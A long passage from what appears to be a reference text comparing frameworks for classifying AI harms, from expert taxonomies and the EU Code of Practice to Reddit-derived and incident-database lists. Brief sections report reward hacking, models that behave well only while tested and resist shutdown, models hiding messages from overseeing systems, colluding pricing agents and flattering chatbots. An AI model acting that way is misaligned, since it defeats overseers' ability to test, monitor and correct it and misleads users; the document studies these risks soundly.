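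Deployers still have more power than the objection suggests, because they control what goes into the model and what happens to its output. The Japanese findings imply that a remedy has to deal with the name itself, and an employer can delete names before an application reaches the model, have a recruiter read every file, or decide not to use a model at all. There are other causes that only the provider can repair. Wang and colleagues accept this, and argue that providers should keep some responsibility because they are few and control the core components.

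To make such repairs, a provider has to recognise when complaints from different customers have the same cause. The employer would record a lost interview and the publisher would record a stereotyped character, under different headings and probably in different words. Unless both also record what the model did, nobody will have much reason to connect the two complaints.

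## The view that general-purpose models bring dangers these frameworks leave out

Some researchers and regulators think taxonomies of social harms drawn from past cases have a serious weakness, because they leave out dangers that come from what a model can do but have not yet hurt anyone. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus is a hazard as soon as it is trained, even if it has no customers. A provider who waits for complaints can't learn of such a danger before it hurts someone. On this view, developers also need frameworks that start from a model's abilities.

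### Weapons, unintended goals and interacting systems

General-purpose models can help people attack others. They can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that acts with limited human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software.

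A model may also pursue a goal that its makers did not intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well, and a model can learn to score well without doing what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *The AI risk repository* describes how a sufficiently capable model might recognise when people are testing it, behave well until the test is over, and later resist being shut down. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, in which people have no clear way to regain it. They relied on evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement does not cover later models. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

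Other failures involve several AI systems at once. *The AI risk repository* summarises work by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, who divide these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In one case of miscoordination, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they shared the goal of clearing a path. An auditor who tested each model alone might find nothing wrong with it. Collusion can occur when pricing programs learn that keeping prices high is more profitable than competing. Language models have also hidden messages to each other in ordinary text, and equally capable systems overseeing them did not detect the messages.

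Shelby and colleagues' categories could record much of the resulting damage. Deaths in a pandemic that began with an AI-assisted weapon would presumably go under "diminished health and well-being". But the same sub-type includes distress from badly timed advertisements. To decide what to test first, a developer needs to know how much worse one is than the other, and the taxonomy does not rank harms.

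### Why these frameworks plan for events that have not happened

Hazard-based frameworks start from a possible source of damage and consider both how likely the damage is and how bad it would be. Both matter when comparing, for example, a hypothetical danger that kills 1,000 people every year with one that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million.

expected deaths per year = probability of the event in a year × deaths if it happens

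The result is 1,000 for both dangers, but they would leave very different records. The chance of ten years passing without the second event is about 99% (0.999^10), so a harm taxonomy compiled from a decade of incidents would almost certainly omit it.

The weak point of the calculation is the probability of one in 1,000. If the true probability were one in 100,000, the expected number of deaths would be 10 a year, and ten uneventful years would barely help distinguish the two cases. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

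### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies this approach. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's web page about the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

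That chapter concerns models with "systemic risk", which in the AI Act means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed these obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and this warning supports Wang and colleagues' doubts about rules based on computing power.

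As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, companies that follow the chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Under ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), they must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Large-scale discrimination could therefore qualify. However, the Code interprets the Act as concerned with risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, so a stereotype that older models repeat just as readily probably would not qualify.

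Companies examine the nature and sources of each possible risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares companies' safety policies with the Code, names three sources: capabilities, propensities and affordances. For cyberattacks, a capability would be skill at finding software flaws, a propensity would be a tendency to act without permission, and an affordance would be internet access. A developer can examine all three before release, although none of them is itself a harm.

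The company then writes scenarios of how the risk could lead to damage, tests the model, estimates the risk and compares it with tiers it defined beforehand. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It also has to estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The evidence includes near misses as well as serious incidents. The European Commission's text invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists do not yet have enough data to assess completely.

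Wang and colleagues would object that the chapter regulates models rather than products. The drafters partly anticipated this. They wrote that companies should consider, where reasonably foreseeable, the software customers may build the model into and the computing power available when people use it. They also recommended cooperating with the companies that adapt a model and consulting people it is likely to affect. Even with these measures, the developer has to guess about uses that do not exist yet.

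### The categories of the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues sort eight risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They use "systemic" for risks that result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, which is not how the AI Act uses the word. The table's matches with the Code's four specified risks are close but not exact. Its matches with Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy are approximate, and neither Bengio's team nor Shelby's proposed them.

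| Category and risk | Specified risk in the EU Code | Where the damage might go in Shelby and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity | None | Technology-facilitated violence; economic loss |
| Malicious use: influence and manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Loss of agency; political and civic harms |
| Malicious use: cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Depends on the target |
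| Malicious use: biological and chemical risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Diminished health and well-being |
| Malfunctions: reliability challenges | None | Information harms, or other headings depending on the failure |
| Malfunctions: loss of control | Loss of control | Depends on what the system does |
| Systemic risks: labour market impacts | None | Macro socio-economic harms |
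| Systemic risks: risks to human autonomy | None | Loss of agency |

The table gives some support to both sides. Most of the damage already fits under a heading in the older categories, as their defenders would expect. But no one can choose a heading for cyberattacks or loss of control until something has happened, which is too late for the list to help prevent it. The first two categories also separate cases that need different safeguards. A developer can respond to a criminal by banning the account, but that will not help if the model gives bad advice to everyone.

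Bengio and colleagues describe robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while the evidence about some future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They found it hard to assess how far material barriers still prevent people from obtaining biological weapons. This leaves a gap in the evidence about the series of obstacles between a would-be attacker's intention and an attack, which Wang and colleagues advise regulators to examine.

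### What 74 frameworks cover

The 2026 version of *The AI risk repository*, by a team based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The original search and enquiries produced 17,288 records, of which 43 met the team's criteria, and later recommendations added 31 more. The team included only documents in English. It also left out frameworks limited to one sector or category of risk, so the figures describe broad lists, not specialised ones such as Katzman and colleagues' types of representational harm.

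The team classified causes separately from hazards and harms. For causes, they recorded whether the original authors attributed a risk to people or AI, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. The original authors attributed 42% of risks to AI and 38% to people, and placed 62% after release and 13% before it. They described 85% of the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as intentional, and 78% of the risks of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation as unintentional. These percentages reflect how authors describe risks and don't measure how often the harms occur.

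The team used seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, for hazards and harms. The last column of the table lists all the subdomains they found in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy.

| Domain | Subdomains | Frameworks that include it | Subdomains found in Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; unequal performance across groups |
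| Privacy and security | 2 | 67% | Compromise of privacy |
| Misinformation | 2 | 47% | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 73% | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 52% | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 77% | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits; environmental harm |
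| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 78% | None |

Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy covers ten subdomains, slightly more than the average of eight (range 1 to 20). The subdomains it leaves out include cyberattacks and weapons, and everything in the last domain: unintended goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, lack of transparency, AI welfare and multi-agent risks. The absence of unreliability fits the earlier observation that the taxonomy has no category for products that do not work. Only 7% of frameworks cover multi-agent risks, and 3% cover AI welfare.

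Some of the other blanks are less convincing. Shelby and colleagues list job losses and deskilling, but the repository leaves their entry blank for the subdomain on inequality and employment. This may be because one person coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary, and put it in the single most relevant subdomain even if it fitted several. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. The count of ten subdomains is therefore best read as a minimum.

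The blanks in the last domain are harder to dismiss, although they arise partly because "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is a hazard in the sense used earlier, which a list of effects would not normally include. The way the team built the domains is probably better evidence of a gap. The team started with Weidinger and colleagues' list and tried to fit the risks from other lists into it. The most common risks that did not fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and competition or poor governance, and the team had to add headings for them. This counts against the claim that the older areas of risk needed only new examples.

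Frameworks that focus on catastrophe have gaps too. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, covers only two subdomains, dangerous capabilities and the one that includes cyberattacks and weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, covers six, but none on discrimination, privacy, misinformation or human-computer interaction. Even the broadest framework, which covers 20 subdomains, leaves out unequal performance across groups. Only 16% of frameworks include that subdomain, so a company that chose a framework at random would probably overlook the kind of problem that Koenecke and colleagues measured in speech recognition.

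*The AI risk repository* does not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another. A company can use it to check for risks it has overlooked, but can't tell from the number of entries which of those risks matters most.

### The reply that safe models do not make a safe society

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in the journal Science, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson accepted that advanced AI may be dangerous but argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. They thought that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers, and that engineers could not deal with them by working on the model alone.

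Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, develop a similar argument about political institutions. They assume that developers have solved the alignment problem, so that models do what their operators intend and have acceptable values. Institutions could still fail, they argue, because AI changes how quickly and cheaply people can act, and how easily anyone can check what was done. An institution has to take in information from the public, process it, and explain its decisions so that people can challenge them. The paper describes six ways in which AI could disrupt this:

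- People's opinions converge because they consult a few similar models.
- Personalised assistants reinforce what each user already believes.
- Government agencies receive more submissions than their staff can read.
- Political content appears faster than anyone can check and correct it.
- Officials and companies rely on AI decisions that nobody can reconstruct.
- Governments that rent models also import the values that AI companies have built into them.

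Submissions to government agencies are the clearest example. Writing a comment on a proposed regulation takes effort, so officials receive few enough to read. If one person uses AI to send thousands of plausible comments, each can be polite, accurate and within the model's rules. A test of individual outputs would find nothing wrong, but the agency might have to stop reading comments carefully. It might also introduce fees or complicated forms, which would keep out people with less money or time. After the 2020 US election, activists did something similar without advanced AI when they flooded local offices, including Maricopa County's, with requests for public records. Staff had to spend substantial time finding documents instead of running elections.

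That case shows how an institution can become overloaded, but not that AI has overloaded one. Some of the paper's other evidence fits its argument poorly. In January 2024, automated calls with a synthetic version of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them not to vote in the primary. This was deliberate deception, which a framework with a category for malicious use already covers. The paper also mentions an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update, which suggests that changing the model can help, at least when the fault is in the model.

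Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the objection that societies will adapt to AI, as they did to the printing press. They answer that institutions have years rather than decades to adapt. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how fast any institution is adapting.

The argument also does little to defend older harm taxonomies. The paper separates its risks from individual harms such as discrimination, fraud and privacy violations, and criticises safety work for concentrating on bias and toxicity as well as catastrophe. Shelby and colleagues include a heading for "political and civic harms", but it is so broad that few developers would think of an agency receiving more messages than it can handle.

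One of the paper's recommendations, "Institutional Safety Levels", resembles the tiers in the EU Code. It would require stronger safeguards as an institution gives AI more important work. A court that uses AI to draft internal memos might need few safeguards. If it began using AI to recommend bail or sentences, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a human approve each decision and provide a way to appeal. The thresholds would depend on both how the court uses the model and the model's capabilities.

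### Do the two kinds of framework compete?

Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, and criminals use it to break into two hospitals and lock the patient records. The first hospital has recent backups and loses an afternoon of work. The second has none and cancels operations for a week, and its poorest patients can't afford to travel elsewhere.

A hazard-based framework is most useful at the start of this chain, where the developer can measure the model's skill, restrict who may use it and watch for suspicious requests. A harm taxonomy is more useful at the end, because it directs attention to delayed treatment, exposed medical details and the patients with nowhere else to go. Both are needed, because investigators who examined only the model would miss the differences between the two hospitals, and if they recorded only the cancelled operations, they might never learn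 that AI had helped the attackers.

This division suits cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a particular ability makes the damage easier to cause. It suits the flood of public comments less well. The ability involved is writing a competent letter, which most customers want, and no test score marks the point at which it becomes dangerous. The danger arises when letters are easy to produce and the agency receiving them has limited staff. The division also doesn't fit the case of an author whose books a developer copied for training, because the author's grievance doesn't depend on what the finished model can do.

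The two kinds of framework are therefore mostly compatible as descriptions, and some of the same people work on both. Shalaleh Rismani, who helped write the taxonomy of sociotechnical harms, was a core writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Nelson was one of its senior advisers. The frameworks compete more directly for attention and money. The report's 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They expected other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, to cover the broader concerns. This division of labour is reasonable if governments read those assessments as well as the report. A company following the EU Code must similarly decide how to divide its own budget. It must assess four named risks every time but identify any others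 itself, so it will probably assign most of its testers to those four.

Ranking by severity also requires someone to decide what counts as severe. Scheuerman and colleagues' interviewees, for instance, disagreed about how severe drug sales are. Under the Code, companies have to justify their risk tiers, but they draft the tiers themselves, and a patient at the second hospital might set them differently.

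## The view that affected people should supply the categories

The patients in the hospital example would not normally help write a company's risk tiers, and people like them have had little say in most harm taxonomies. Researchers, companies and regulators wrote nearly all the lists described so far. Some researchers argue that the people AI harms should supply the categories, because expert lists fall behind as the uses of AI change and because affected people know things that are missing from the literature.

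Experts' lists of harms lag behind events because someone has to suffer a harm, a researcher has to study it and publish the results, and whoever is compiling the taxonomy has to find the paper. Shelby and colleagues stopped collecting texts four months before ChatGPT came out. For *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2023 and acknowledged that they had not fully captured the effects of consumer AI products that had spread since then.

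### What affected people know

Their review also gives an example of knowledge that experts can lack. Engineers often judge automatic captions by word error rate, but deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers in one study had more trouble with faulty punctuation than with misspelt words. Captions with every word right but poor punctuation could therefore get a perfect score and still be tiring to follow.

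*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people in the United States who had lived experience of mental health problems and had suffered some negative psychological effect from using conversational AI. Of the 290 experiences analysed, 70% involved ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. About half of the experiences had interfered with daily activities, and 8% had effects that lasted up to a year or more. The survey included only people who had had a bad experience, so these figures don't show how common such experiences are.

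The researchers used the answers to compile a list of 19 harmful AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts, and then asked seven people with lived experience to check it in workshops. The researchers criticise earlier taxonomies, including the one by Shelby and colleagues, for concentrating on well-documented risks and treating psychological harm as a sub-category. Listing contexts separately is useful because the same reply can help one person and hurt another. For example, strict advice on counting calories might suit most people who ask for it but endanger someone recovering from an eating disorder.

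Some harms may be visible only to the user they affect. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms from AI products that adapt to each user over time. Auditors often rely on simulated conversations and define harm by averaging over broad groups, but the harm may depend on how one person interprets a long series of exchanges. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user's father has died and keeps adding condolences to its answers about work. A tester with a new account would not see the condolences, and comparing men with women would not reveal the problem. Even someone who read the full record might think the messages were kind. The work is a position paper and does not measure how often such harms occur.

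The argument gives companies a good reason to ask users about harm, but it doesn't show that users have to supply the categories, because the bereaved user's complaint fits under "diminished health and well-being" in the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. To find out whether users' reports would lead to different categories, someone has to collect many reports and build a list of categories from them.

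### A list built from Reddit posts

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, did this with posts from Reddit, a website divided into discussion forums called subreddits. The team, based mainly at Google, used the company's inexpensive language model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite at every stage:

1. **Filtering.** The researchers chose the 1,000 subreddits with the highest proportions of posts about AI harm and collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model kept the 575,000 posts that it classified as describing a harm from AI.
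2. **Summarising.** For each post, the model recorded six features, such as who was affected and how serious the writer thought the harm was. It then wrote a summary of two or three sentences.
3. **Extracting concepts.** The model reduced the summaries to 1.6 million short phrases, such as "API token leaks".
4. **Merging.** It combined phrases with similar meanings, 200 at a time, until about 43,000 remained.
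5. **Organising.** The researchers gave the model the 20,000 most common phrases in a single prompt and told it to arrange them in two levels, with a definition for each entry.

The result was a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 sub-categories. The model then classified the full posts, assigning each to every category that applied. The computing cost about $3,515 in total, so a company or regulator could afford to repeat the exercise every few months.

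Rowe and colleagues built their taxonomy from Reddit users' complaints, but a language model named the categories and decided what each one covered. They describe the process as entirely bottom-up because they gave the model no existing list of harms. This is slightly overstated. The six features in the summaries came partly from earlier ways of categorising AI harms, and the model may have absorbed other taxonomies in training. The model also seems to have imposed some order of its own. The instructions allowed between two and eight sub-categories in each category, but eleven of the twelve categories have exactly four, and harms are unlikely to be so evenly distributed.

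### How far to trust the sorting

At each stage, two researchers checked a sample of the model's work and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Stage | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 100 posts, half kept and half rejected by the model | 84% classified correctly |
| Recording features | 94 posts | 86% correct overall, but 67% for who was using the AI |
| Summarising | 100 summaries | 93% described a harm that was in the post; 96% included the main one |
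| Assigning categories | 129 labels on 60 posts | 89% correct |

The filter had a precision of 70%, so if the sample is typical, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it kept do not concern AI harm. The researchers accepted this because they preferred including irrelevant posts to missing harms, and they expected the later sorting to remove the irrelevant ones. However, fewer than 4% of posts ended up under "other", so many irrelevant posts probably received a category anyway.

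They also report a recall of 97%, meaning that the filter found 97% of the posts about harm in the sample. This figure is likely to be too high for the whole collection. Half the sample consisted of rejected posts, and one of those 50 was really about harm. In the full collection, the model rejected about nine posts for every one it kept:

missed posts ≈ 5.18 million rejected × 1/50 ≈ 104,000

correctly kept posts ≈ 575,000 × 0.70 ≈ 402,000

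recall ≈ 402,000 / (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 79%

This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single missed post, but it suggests that the filter may have lost many relevant posts.

The two researchers initially agreed on only 72% of the category labels. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to vague posts and to the fluid boundaries of sociotechnical harms, which also made D.K.'s job interview hard to sort. The check covered only whether the labels the model assigned were right, so it doesn't measure how often the model left out a label that applied.

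### What the Reddit list adds

Posts could belong to several categories, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

| Category | Share of posts | Example of a sub-category |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 45% | Subscriptions and paywalls |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 16% | Calculation errors |
| Psychological distress | 14% | Addiction and over-reliance |
| Technical glitches and outages | 14% | Chatbots forgetting earlier conversation |
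| Platform governance | 14% | Wrongful account bans |
| Privacy violations | 13% | Training on people's data without consent |
| Bias and unfairness | 12% | Unjust management of gig workers |
| Financial harm | 11% | Job displacement |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 9% | Malfunctioning smart devices and robots |
| Misleading content | 8% | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | Leaked passwords and access keys |
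| Intellectual property | 2% | Imitation of an artist's style |

The team compared the Reddit list with the 24 subdomains in *The AI risk repository*. The list fully covered 13, including all those under discrimination, privacy, security and misinformation. It partly covered eight; for instance, it includes cyberattacks but not weapons development. It missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm and AI welfare. Nine of the eleven subdomains it missed or partly covered were in the domains on socioeconomic harm and on the safety and failures of AI systems.

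Some of the matches are loose. The team counted "unequal performance across groups" as fully covered, partly because of posts by gig workers about unpredictable pay. Those workers may well have a grievance, but unpredictable pay is a different problem from a speech recogniser making more mistakes with Black speakers.

The Reddit list, in turn, has several entries that the expert list lacks, including unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, the use of customers' data for training without proper consent, the burden of premature AI adoption at work, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. The posts about work describe managers who do not know what AI can do but order staff to use it, and leave them to figure it out and correct the results. The Reddit list also divides privacy into personal information, business secrets, consent to training, and surveillance, while the expert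 list has one subdomain for private information. The distinction is useful because each problem needs a different solution. Better separation between accounts could stop one customer's data from appearing in another's chat, but it would not help an employee whose manager uses AI to monitor phone calls.

Most of these additions would still fit under older headings, such as grief under well-being and a gig worker's missing pay under loss of income. The posts therefore give some support to the view that broad categories still apply to new technology, but they are stronger evidence that experts need help with the more specific entries. A developer who reads "privacy violation" might not think of customers who opt out of training and find that an update has opted them back in. One Reddit user had started keeping a dated record of privacy settings for this reason.

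Posts can also reveal harms to third parties, whose experiences do not appear in a product's own records. One patient, whose clinic used AI to take notes during appointments, worried about errors in the medical record but feared that refusing would annoy the doctors and lead to worse care. The company that made the software would have seen only an ordinary recording.

### The older categories applied to disability

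Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri combined an expert list with accounts from affected people. They applied Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy to 76 publications on algorithms and disability, concentrating on research that included disabled people's own experiences. They recorded 175 instances of harm, grouped them into 48 patterns, and found every sub-type in the original taxonomy except environmental harm. Interpersonal harms were the most common, with 61 instances, and allocative harms made up 10%. The researchers warn that these proportions reflect what the studies examined, not how often each harm occurs.

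Three patterns specific to disability were missing from the original taxonomy:

- **Inability to verify output.** A blind person who relies on software to describe a photograph may have no way to check the description. An explanation that highlights part of the picture is no help either.
- **Rushed or forced adoption.** An organisation may replace a human sign language interpreter with cheaper automatic translation that works badly but appears to meet its legal duties.
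- **Legitimising the medical model of disability.** This model treats disability as a defect to be fixed, whereas a social model attributes it to a lack of support from a person's surroundings. Software designed to detect "abnormal" behaviour can reinforce the medical model even when its output is accurate.

Forced adoption resembles the Reddit complaints about premature use of AI at work, so two quite different methods revealed a similar problem. Verification was harder to classify. The paper describes it as a quality-of-service harm in the introduction but as an interpersonal harm in the results. Both classifications are reasonable because the software serves blind users worse and also makes them dependent on it.

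The review shows that the categories suit a population that earlier work on race and gender had often neglected. It provides much less evidence about general-purpose models, because most of its sources concern narrower systems, such as image description, automatic captions, hiring software and gig platforms. A few deal with chatbots or image generators. In one, disabled participants tested a chatbot that wrote a story about a man called Tom. When asked why Tom couldn't play basketball, the chatbot replied that it was because he was in a wheelchair. The review classifies this as misinformation, although it could equally be classified as stereotyping.

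### Who posts, and what counts as harm

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They also did not test how well their method works in languages other than English. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's national survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 67% of the UK public reported encountering some form of AI-related harm at least a few times. False information was the most common, at 61%, followed by financial fraud and deepfakes at 58% each. Fraud and deepfakes each account for only about 3% of the Reddit posts. Shares of people and shares of posts are not directly comparable, and someone can encounter a deepfake without being its victim. But the contrast suggests that the number of posts about a harm is a poor guide to how many people encounter it.

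Many complaints also describe things that most people would not call harms. The largest sub-category, with 99,458 posts, covers minor annoyances such as formatting errors and long-winded answers. Rowe and colleagues accept that policymakers can give routine complaints a lower priority.

Fears are harder to classify. The team counted them as harms if they caused distress, and anxiety about AI accounts for half the posts on psychological harm. One user had confided intrusive thoughts to a chatbot, then deleted the account and was terrified that the chats would leak or that the police would be alerted, but reported neither event. In this reference's terms, the distress is a harm, while stored chats that could leak are a hazard. A company that recorded the post only as a privacy violation would count a leak that may never have happened.

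*Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) separates experiential harm, in which people feel bad, from pragmatic harm, in which their beliefs, attitudes or behaviour change. The researchers showed people machine learning errors that either reinforced or contradicted stereotypes. Errors that reinforced stereotypes caused sizeable experiential harm, especially among women, but little immediate pragmatic harm, though a brief experiment can't rule out changes that build up slowly. A complaint is therefore good evidence of how somebody feels, but it can't establish that a stereotype has changed how other people treat that person. Shelby and colleagues' definition of harm as an adverse lived experience would include the feeling itself.

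### Harms that nobody posts about

People rarely report effects that are slow, distant or hard to trace to a particular product. More than 70% of the Reddit posts concern harm to the writer. Rowe and colleagues found some posts about concentrated power and environmental damage, but too few to form categories. Their method made this more likely. They told the model to keep hypothetical discussions only if the writer clearly expressed psychological harm, so it should have rejected a calm argument that AI will give a few companies too much power. The model also built the final list from the most common phrases, which makes rare harms less likely to appear, however serious they are.

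Automated hiring accounts for about 1% of the posts, perhaps partly because rejected applicants can see so little of the hiring process. Unlike Kyle Behm, some may never learn that software was involved, and even those who do cannot compare their scores with anyone else's.

Some people don't recognise the harm even when they know they are using AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. In one group of about 50 cases, users had adopted elaborate false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and appeared to have acted on them. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In another group of about 50, users had sent messages drafted by the AI to partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately.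 Users who regretted their messages might well complain online, but those who still held false beliefs might recommend the product. Users did rate conversations with more potential for distortion more favourably than average. A worried relative could still post about the harm, which is a reason to collect accounts from third parties as well as users.

### Who can speak for everyone a model affects?

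Better surveys could reach people who don't use Reddit, but the developer of a model with almost unlimited uses would still have to decide whom to ask. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) that this limits how far affected communities can shape such a model, and they call the limit a "participatory ceiling". The developer of a single-task tool can invite its likely users to help define the problem or choose the tests, but a company training a general-purpose model has no obvious group to invite.

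Suresh and colleagues reviewed existing attempts at participation and found they gave participants little power. In one common method, paid workers compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to adjust the model. In another, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a model's behaviour. Neither method let participants decide whether the company should build the model or what it should be used for. Reddit users had even less influence, since nobody asked them anything and a language model interpreted their posts.

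The paper recommends involving people at two more specific levels. The first is a field such as health care or journalism, where participants could agree on shared rules, data and tests. The second is a single product, such as a chatbot that answers questions about fertility, where patients and doctors could discuss harms they understand. Developers of other health products could reuse the shared work. This fits well with Wang, Selbst and colleagues' emphasis on particular uses, but it also shares a weakness of that approach, because a panel discussing fertility advice has little reason to raise the electricity used to train the underlying model or the power of the company that owns it.

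## Do reported incidents fit the categories, and who is harmed?

People can report only the harms they notice, so researchers also study news reports of AI causing harm, collected in several public databases. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Megan Li, Wendy Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used two of these databases to study generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. They examined what harms it causes, how those harms arise and whom they affect.

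### How the team coded 499 incidents

Li and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database with a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. For each one they recorded the type of output, who was harmed, what the harm was, and every failure mode that contributed. They started with harm categories from Abercrombie and colleagues and Weidinger and colleagues, and failure categories from Raji and colleagues, and revised them as they read the incidents. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion.

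Two of the researchers' rules affect the results. First, if a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as though the decision had been wrong. Some of the "harms" in the study are therefore only possible harms. Second, they recorded at most two harms per incident. If there were more, they kept the most severe, judging severity partly by how large a group was affected, which favours harm to a whole society over harm to one user.

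Li and Bickersteth, in *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a set of slides about the study, show how the coding works. A lawyer in Colorado Springs filed a motion that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The court denied the motion, and the lawyer faced legal repercussions. They coded the incident as follows:

- **Failure modes:** hallucination, in which a system presents something false as fact, and improper use, in which someone fails to check the output on a task that requires professional training.
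- **Harms:** one reputational, and one to human rights and civil liberties.
- **People affected:** the lawyer, who used the system, and the lawyer's client, who did not.

The motion would have contained no invented cases if ChatGPT had cited real ones or if the lawyer had looked them up. The coding therefore suggests two remedies, a more reliable model and better-informed lawyers, whereas a list of effects would show only a damaged reputation and a client who had lost a motion. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce said she had not realised that ChatGPT could make things up, which supports the researchers' call for basic public education about AI.

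The two coded harms also leave out the time that somebody at the court presumably spent searching for cases that did not exist. The record does not show whether the motion would have succeeded with real citations, so the client may have lost a great deal or almost nothing.

### One new harm among 41

The team needed 41 harms, in 12 categories, to describe all the incidents. Only one harm was missing from the earlier lists. It occurred in 26 incidents, and the team called it "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that AI output floods a place intended for human work. Several magazines, for instance, received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped accepting submissions online. Job application portals can have the same problem. The harm resembles the flood of public comments that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues feared would overwhelm government agencies.

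One new harm in 41 is good evidence that the older categories carry over, but it makes the fit look better than it was. Li and colleagues also heavily altered four existing harms: loss of intellectual property or personality rights, loss of productivity, erosion of due process, and cyberattacks. Together with the new one, these account for 123 of the 802 harms they recorded, or 15%. They also turned privacy from a single harm into a category. The test was not very demanding, because researchers who start with a long list can usually find an entry that roughly fits, and Abercrombie and colleagues had drawn up their list for the project that runs one of the two databases.

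The failure categories needed more revision because Raji and colleagues had concentrated on engineering, while many of the new incidents came from what people did with a working product.

| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Main failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use (23) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56); breaking the norms of a context (36); weakness against hostile prompts (19) |
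| Design | 112 | Problems with collecting and using data (86); poor training data (25) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer did not anticipate (6); unclear information about what a model can do (3) |

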